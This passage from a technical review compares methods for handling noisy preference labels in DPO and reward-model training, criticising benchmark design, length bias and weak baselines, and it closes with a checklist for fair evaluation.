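All four methods pass easily on harmful prompts, but none passes on helpfulness. Wang and colleagues suggest that the data on harmful prompts may be noisier, and that helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict. The conflict could produce this pattern even if few labels were mistakes. Helpfulness labels that favour full answers to risky questions would tend to get a low preference strength, and flipping them makes the reward model stricter. Harmless questions that sound dangerous would be a useful extra test, because a policy that had become too cautious would do worse on them.

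The results also depend heavily on the opponent. Against the supervised model that training started from, the same four policies won 90 to 95 of the 100 news comparisons. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the starting model's poor performance outside Reddit. A remedy tested only against its starting model can look excellent even when ordinary training would have done nearly as well.

### Longer answers

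Wang and colleagues also ran two public benchmarks of open-ended questions. MT-Bench scores are out of 10, and Arena-Hard gives a win rate against the ordinary policy.

| Reward model | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.82 | 50.0% | 338 |
| Margin | 6.11 | 53.8% | 356 |
| Flipped labels | 6.22 | 55.2% | 364 |
| Flipped labels and margin | 6.27 | 52.0% | 366 |
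| LSAM | 6.32 | 55.3% | 386 |

Every remedy scored higher and also produced longer answers. LSAM had the best scores and the longest answers, 14% longer than the ordinary policy's. AI judges often favour longer answers, so some of the gain may come from length rather than better labels. Length can't explain all of the gain, though, because adding a margin to the flipped labels lowered the Arena-Hard score by three points while leaving the answers about as long.

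In their own GPT-4 comparisons, Wang and colleagues randomised the order of the responses to deal with position bias. They relied on the judge following its instructions to deal with length bias, and didn't report length-adjusted win rates.

### Seven remedies against plain DPO

Most remedies appear in separate papers with different models and data, so they are hard to compare. Cho and colleagues trained models with many of them under the same conditions while testing PLC-DPO, which can reverse a label that conflicts with the policy.

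cDPO generally did worse than plain DPO in Cho and colleagues' tests. They trained three base models on UltraFeedback without adding noise and compared the two methods on seven sets of prompts. cDPO's win rate was below 50% in 18 of the 21 comparisons and averaged 46.1%. Two of its three wins came on MT-Bench, which has only 80 prompts. The seven results for each base model come from one trained policy, so the 21 comparisons are closer to three independent observations. Still, the direction is the same as in Chowdhury and colleagues' film-review test. Cho and colleagues don't give the smoothing rate, and cDPO might have lost by less with a smaller one.

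A larger comparison covers four datasets, with up to three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on each, but leaves out cDPO. Its 57 results are win rates against DPO trained on the same data, each measured on one set of prompts. No noise was added to any of the datasets.

| Method | UltraFeedback (21 results) | HH_Golden (15) | Nectar (14) | ORPO-mix (7) | All 57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 60.7 | 74.3 | 50.6 | 50.2 | 60.5 |
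| "rDPO" | 45.4 | 78.9 | 49.2 | 48.1 | 55.5 |
| Dr.DPO | 50.2 | 52.7 | 48.5 | 49.2 | 50.3 |
| γ-PO | 49.6 | 51.2 | 48.7 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| RE-PO | 48.0 | 50.4 | 49.9 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| ROPO | 59.6 | 39.0 | 34.6 | 48.9 | 46.7 |

Dr.DPO, a 2025 method by Wu and colleagues, weights whole pairs to limit the influence of unreliable ones.

The overall averages depend heavily on HH_Golden. Without it, PLC-DPO's average falls to 55.6% and rDPO's to 47.1%, which is below plain DPO's. HH_Golden should have few wrong labels because its chosen responses were improved, so PLC-DPO's largest gain came where it probably had the fewest errors to correct. One possible reason for this gain is that reversing part of the training signal keeps score gaps from growing, which could help when DPO overfits to very easy pairs. If so, a larger β or a shorter run might do the same for plain DPO.

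On Nectar and ORPO-mix, which Cho and colleagues describe as comparatively clean, no method's win rate averaged more than 51%. ROPO was the least predictable method. It nearly matched PLC-DPO on UltraFeedback, but in its worst result, on Nectar, it won only 12.7% of comparisons. PLC-DPO's worst result was 41.2%.

It is unclear which method Cho and colleagues ran as rDPO. Their list of baselines cites a paper by Park and colleagues about separating length from quality in DPO, while their related work section cites Chowdhury and colleagues' correction for flipped labels. The appendix on baseline settings doesn't resolve this, and it gives no assumed flip rate. These numbers therefore aren't evidence for or against the flipped-label correction.

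Anthropic's original data, which isn't among the 57 results, is a better example of natural noise. With Qwen2.5-7B, PLC-DPO averaged 56.5% against DPO, compared with 53.1% for ROPO, 52.0% for rDPO and 46.7% for RE-PO. All the methods eventually made the policy worse, because its own responses had become better than those in the old training pairs. PLC-DPO declined later than the others. It was also the only method whose best checkpoint scored above the starting model on Anthropic's prompts, so with the other methods it would have been better to leave this dataset out.

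### Adding flips to the training labels

Cho and colleagues also swapped the two responses in a random share of UltraFeedback pairs and retrained Qwen2.5-1.5B. The table shows win rates on the 80 Vicuna prompts against DPO trained on the unmodified labels. The first column comes from their main comparison, which used the same model and baseline.

| Method | No flips | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
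| PLC-DPO | 66.9 | 66.9 | 65.6 | 71.3 | 61.9 |
| ROPO | 58.8 | 55.6 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 56.9 |
| RE-PO | 61.3 | 46.9 | 48.1 | 40.6 | 38.8 |
| Dr.DPO | 53.1 | 51.3 | 46.3 | 43.1 | 33.8 |
| γ-PO | 52.5 | 51.9 | 48.8 | 43.8 | 31.3 |
| "rDPO" | 54.4 | 49.4 | 46.9 | 35.0 | 26.9 |

PLC-DPO and ROPO clearly hold up better than the other methods when 20% or 30% of the labels are flipped. Small differences mean little, because the standard error of a win rate on 80 prompts is more than five points. Two of the apparent effects are implausibly large. Doubling the flips from 10% to 20% appeared to help both leading methods, and flipping 5% appeared to lower RE-PO's win rate by 14 points. The table also has no row for plain DPO trained on the flipped labels, so it doesn't show how much of the usual damage each method prevents.

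A second test does compare each method with DPO trained on the same labels. On Nectar, PLC-DPO's average win rate against DPO was 50.0% with no labels flipped, 56.5% with 20% flipped and 72.3% with 30% flipped. ROPO's rose from 25.9% to 56.5% and then 69.3%. On ORPO-mix, both started near 50% and reached about 69% with 30% flipped. These win rates rise partly because DPO gets worse, so a high one doesn't mean the policy is better than one trained on clean labels. The results do suggest that either method is a good precaution if a developer expects many random flips, but on Nectar ROPO does much worse than DPO if the labels turn out to be sound.

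Cho and colleagues also tested near-ties by replacing up to 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs that had equal scores. PLC-DPO's win rate over DPO trained on the same data rose from 58.3% to 68.5%. RE-PO reached only 51.6%.

### A different seed and a different judge

Most of these results come from a single training run. To see how much runs vary, Cho and colleagues repeated three methods with three random seeds on UltraFeedback and compared every policy with the DPO model from the first seed.

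| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | UltraFeedback | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.6 ± 2.7 | 46.9 ± 3.1 | 41.3 ± 7.8 |
| ROPO | 58.1 ± 0.9 | 55.8 ± 0.5 | 58.5 ± 2.5 |
| PLC-DPO | 59.4 ± 1.5 | 54.8 ± 1.6 | 66.3 ± 7.0 |

In the DPO row, the model from the first seed scores 50% against itself, so the other two must have averaged about 37% on Vicuna. Changing only the seed moved the result by about 13 points. PLC-DPO still beats DPO after allowing for this variation, especially on the two larger sets of prompts. It does not clearly beat ROPO, which did slightly better on UltraFeedback, and the gap between them on AlpacaEval 2 is about one standard deviation.

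Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model, was the usual judge. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the Qwen2.5-7B policies, the gains shrank by roughly half. PLC-DPO's win rate fell from 61.4% to 56.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 76.9% to 61.3% on Vicuna. ROPO scored 56.5% and 55.0% with Claude. Claude judged only 200 of the 805 AlpacaEval 2 prompts, and the two methods differed by half a win on those. The policies may have learnt features that Skywork-Reward-V2 scores too highly.

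Cho and colleagues developed PLC-DPO, the method that came first, and compared three presets for it before using the most aggressive one throughout. They trained every method with the same learning rate, a β of 0.01 and one pass through the data, and they don't report tuning any of these for DPO. The preset alone doesn't explain the gain, because PLC-DPO's average win rate over DPO ranged from 52.9% to 64.4% in 24 further runs that changed one of its settings at a time. Trying as many settings for DPO might have closed part of that gap.

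### Reward models on new kinds of prompt

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, directly test the older remedies without added noise. They trained reward models based on two small Gemma models, using 40,000 or 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a mixed collection of preference data. They then measured accuracy on held-out pairs and on three benchmarks from other sources. The table shows the change in accuracy from an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, in percentage points, averaged over the four combinations of base model and dataset size.

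| Method | Held-out pairs | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | −0.2 | −1.6 | +1.1 | +0.4 |
| Margin | +0.4 | 0.0 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Ensemble | +0.7 | +0.9 | +1.7 | +0.6 |
| Bayesian model | +3.8 | +7.9 | +4.4 | +4.8 |

Label smoothing and margins made almost no difference on average. Their individual results on RewardBench ranged from about three points worse to two points better, so a single run could have made them look harmful or helpful. The ensemble helped a little more consistently.

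The Bayesian model, which is Duan and colleagues' own, doesn't try to find wrong labels. An ordinary reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of many internal features, which can be positive or negative. The Bayesian version uses

r(x, y) = Σₖ θₖ(x, y) · Φₖ

where θₖ measures how strongly feature k is present in a response and Φₖ is the weight of that feature across the whole dataset. Both must be non-negative, and the model treats both as uncertain quantities with a probability distribution. Training maximises the usual Bradley–Terry likelihood minus a KL penalty that pulls most of them towards zero. The idea is that a feature such as length should lose its weight unless it helps across the dataset.

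The approach improved accuracy on all four tests in every setting, though the gain was smaller with the stronger base model. On RewardBench, the gain was 8.0 points for the older Gemma model with 40,000 pairs and 2.0 points for the newer one with 400,000. InfoRM, an earlier method that restricts how much information the score can use, came close on RewardBench and did better in one of the four settings. Duan and colleagues report improvements of up to 16.7% over the ordinary model when 40% of labels were flipped.

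They also checked for length bias on difficult pairs from RM-Bench, where the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.12. Accuracy on those pairs rose only slightly, from 33.6% for the ordinary model to about 36% (judging by the published averages) for the Bayesian one. Both are well below the 50% expected from guessing.

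The evidence that the policy improves is weaker. Duan and colleagues used the reward model to train two 8-billion-parameter policies with PPO and report average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points over eight benchmarks. However, the reported averages for the starting models don't match their individual benchmark scores. When recalculated from those scores, the gains are 7.5 and 0.2 points. About two-thirds of the 7.5-point gain comes from one trivia benchmark, where the starting model scored only 32.6%. The improvement there may partly reflect a change in how the policy formats answers. On the second policy, four of the five competing methods have a higher recalculated average than Duan and colleagues' method.

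Two experts also compared one of the policies with its starting model on 50 pairs of responses. One preferred the trained policy 52% of the time and the starting model 42%, while the other preferred the trained policy 50% of the time and the starting model 20%. This is encouraging, but the comparison was again with the starting model, and a policy trained with an ordinary reward model might have won as often.

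### When caution helps only on corrupted labels

DPO-PRO is a cautious version of DPO for soft labels. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, assume that the true probability of preferring a response may differ from the soft label q by up to √(ρq(1 − q)), and train against the worst case. In terms of the score gap g, this adds a penalty to the DPO loss:

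penalty = √(ρq(1 − q)) · |g|

with a cap that keeps the adjusted label between 0 and 1. If q is 0.7 and ρ is 0.03, a model that agrees with the label trains as though it were 0.62, so its target gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.49. The penalty vanishes when q is 0 or 1. DPO-PRO is then identical to DPO, and it does nothing for a dataset of hard labels unless the developer smooths them first.

Kim and colleagues used a reward model called Eurus to define the true preferences on UltraFeedback, then mixed in reversed preferences. The table shows how often Phi-3-mini's responses beat the dataset's chosen ones, according to Eurus and to GPT-4o-mini.

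| Method | Eurus, no noise | Eurus, 30% noise | GPT-4o-mini, no noise | GPT-4o-mini, 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 43.8 | 36.2 |
| Dr.DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 44.9 | 38.8 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 43.2 | 35.2 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 40.3 | 33.5 |

The DPO-PRO paper states that DPO-PRO leads at every noise level when the reward model judges the responses, but its table shows DPO-PRO behind both other methods at 30% noise. Without noise, DPO-PRO leads only when the judge is the model that supplied the training labels.

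DPO-PRO ranks first at 60% noise, but that condition is a poor test because methods do better the less they learn from the data. A response that 95% of clean labels would favour is favoured by only 41% of the noisy labels, so a method that learns from them learns the reverse of nearly every preference. With Eurus as the judge, the most cautious setting had the highest win rate.

In Kim and colleagues' second task, which is much further from ordinary chat, a language model writes reward functions for a programme that allocates service calls to mothers, following instructions such as giving priority to young and low-income women. Without added noise, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons, Dr.DPO 40.0% and DPO-PRO 35.3%. With 30% noise, DPO fell to 45.0%, while Dr.DPO rose to 54.8% and DPO-PRO to 63.9%. Noise is unlikely to have improved DPO-PRO by almost 29 points, so chance probably plays a large part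 in these figures. Taken at face value, they mean that DPO-PRO lowers the win rate by about 20 percentage points relative to DPO when no noise is added.

PORT changes the weight of individual tokens instead of whole pairs. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, argue that a rejected response may contain good passages and a chosen one bad passages. At each position, the method compares how probable the policy finds the two responses' tokens, ranked among all tokens in the batch, and multiplies that position's contribution to the score gap by

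weight = γ · exp(−ρ · (rank of rejected token − rank of chosen token))

The ranks run from 0 to 1, so with the published settings of γ = 1.5 and ρ = 0.3, every weight lies between 1.1 and 2.0. Two tokens of equal rank each get a weight of 1.5, which has the same effect as raising β by 50%. PORT therefore changes the overall scale of the gap as well as the relative weight of tokens. The natural control is DPO with β raised by 50%, which the main comparisons don't include. PORT also matches tokens only by position, although the tenth words of two different answers are usually unrelated.

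Zhu and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions with simulated feedback, and trained each method with three seeds. The table gives the win rates, as judged by GPT.

| Method | LLaMA2-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 56.8 ± 0.9 | 46.3 ± 1.2 |
| cDPO | 60.5 ± 0.3 | 46.9 ± 0.8 |
| rDPO | 62.1 ± 0.9 | 50.4 ± 1.0 |
| Dr.DPO | 61.6 ± 1.0 | 52.5 ± 0.8 |
| PORT | 67.6 ± 1.8 | 53.6 ± 1.4 |

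The rDPO here is Chowdhury and colleagues' correction. It beat cDPO on both models, as the theory of uniform flips predicts. This result is useful support for rDPO because it comes from a team promoting a different method. cDPO also beat plain DPO, which it did not do in the film-review test. SamS, which chooses the training pairs for each batch, did about as well as PORT (53.8%) with Qwen3-4B.

Zhu and colleagues also tested the policies on prompts from a different source, the PKU-Beaver safety dataset. After training on Anthropic's harmlessness data with 30% of labels flipped, 55% of PORT's responses to these prompts were safe, compared with 42% for DPO, 48% for cDPO and 49% for rDPO. They also report GPT win rates, but methods with the same safety rate have nearly identical win rates, so the two measures amount to one piece of evidence.

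All these tests use added noise, so they don't show whether PORT helps with the labels annotators actually gave. Zhu and colleagues' analysis gives a reason to doubt that it does. With uniform flips, their condition for an improvement holds only once the flip rate exceeds the average probability the model gives to the wrong order. That probability is 0.5 at the start of training, so the guarantee doesn't apply until the model separates most pairs well. They also list wDPO (or CompassDPO), which limits the influence of outlying pairs, among their baselines, but leave it out of the main results.

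Of these methods, Dr.DPO has the most independent evidence, since all three comparisons used it as a baseline. Without added noise, it was about level with DPO on UltraFeedback in tests by Kim and colleagues and by Cho and colleagues. With 30% of the labels flipped, it beat DPO trained on the same labels by one to ten points, depending on the task, model and judge. The largest gap was on the reward-function task, where Dr.DPO had trailed DPO by 15 points without added noise. The other gaps were about eight points or less.

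### A checklist for a fair test

A developer choosing between remedies can avoid most of these problems by planning the test before training anything:

- Get clean test labels. People who haven't seen any model's scores should check a few hundred pairs, including ones on which the annotators and the scoring models disagree. Accuracy on disputed pairs should be reported separately, because that is where a remedy can do harm.
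- Train on natural noise. The main result should use the labels as annotators gave them. Random flips are a useful extra test, but flips concentrated on one kind of pair are harder and more realistic. The flip rate should stay below one half.
- Tune the DPO baseline. Plain DPO should get as many attempts as the remedy to find a good β, learning rate and stopping point. If the remedy drops pairs or repeats some of them, the baseline needs the same number of training steps.
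- Control for length. Report the average length of the responses and a length-adjusted win rate. If the gain disappears among responses of similar length, the remedy has mainly taught the policy to write more.
- Use several seeds and enough prompts. If win rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two methods with three runs each has a standard error of about 2.4 points. Within a single run, it takes about 780 decided comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%, and about 190 for 60%. Eighty prompts are enough only for a win rate of around 65%.
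- Use an independent judge. It should not have labelled the training pairs, set their margins or helped to choose the remedy's settings. It should see each pair in both orders, and people should check a sample of its verdicts.
- Set aside new kinds of prompt. Nobody should look at the results on them until the settings are final. The opponent there should be a policy trained with plain DPO or an ordinary reward model, since beating the starting model shows only that training helped.
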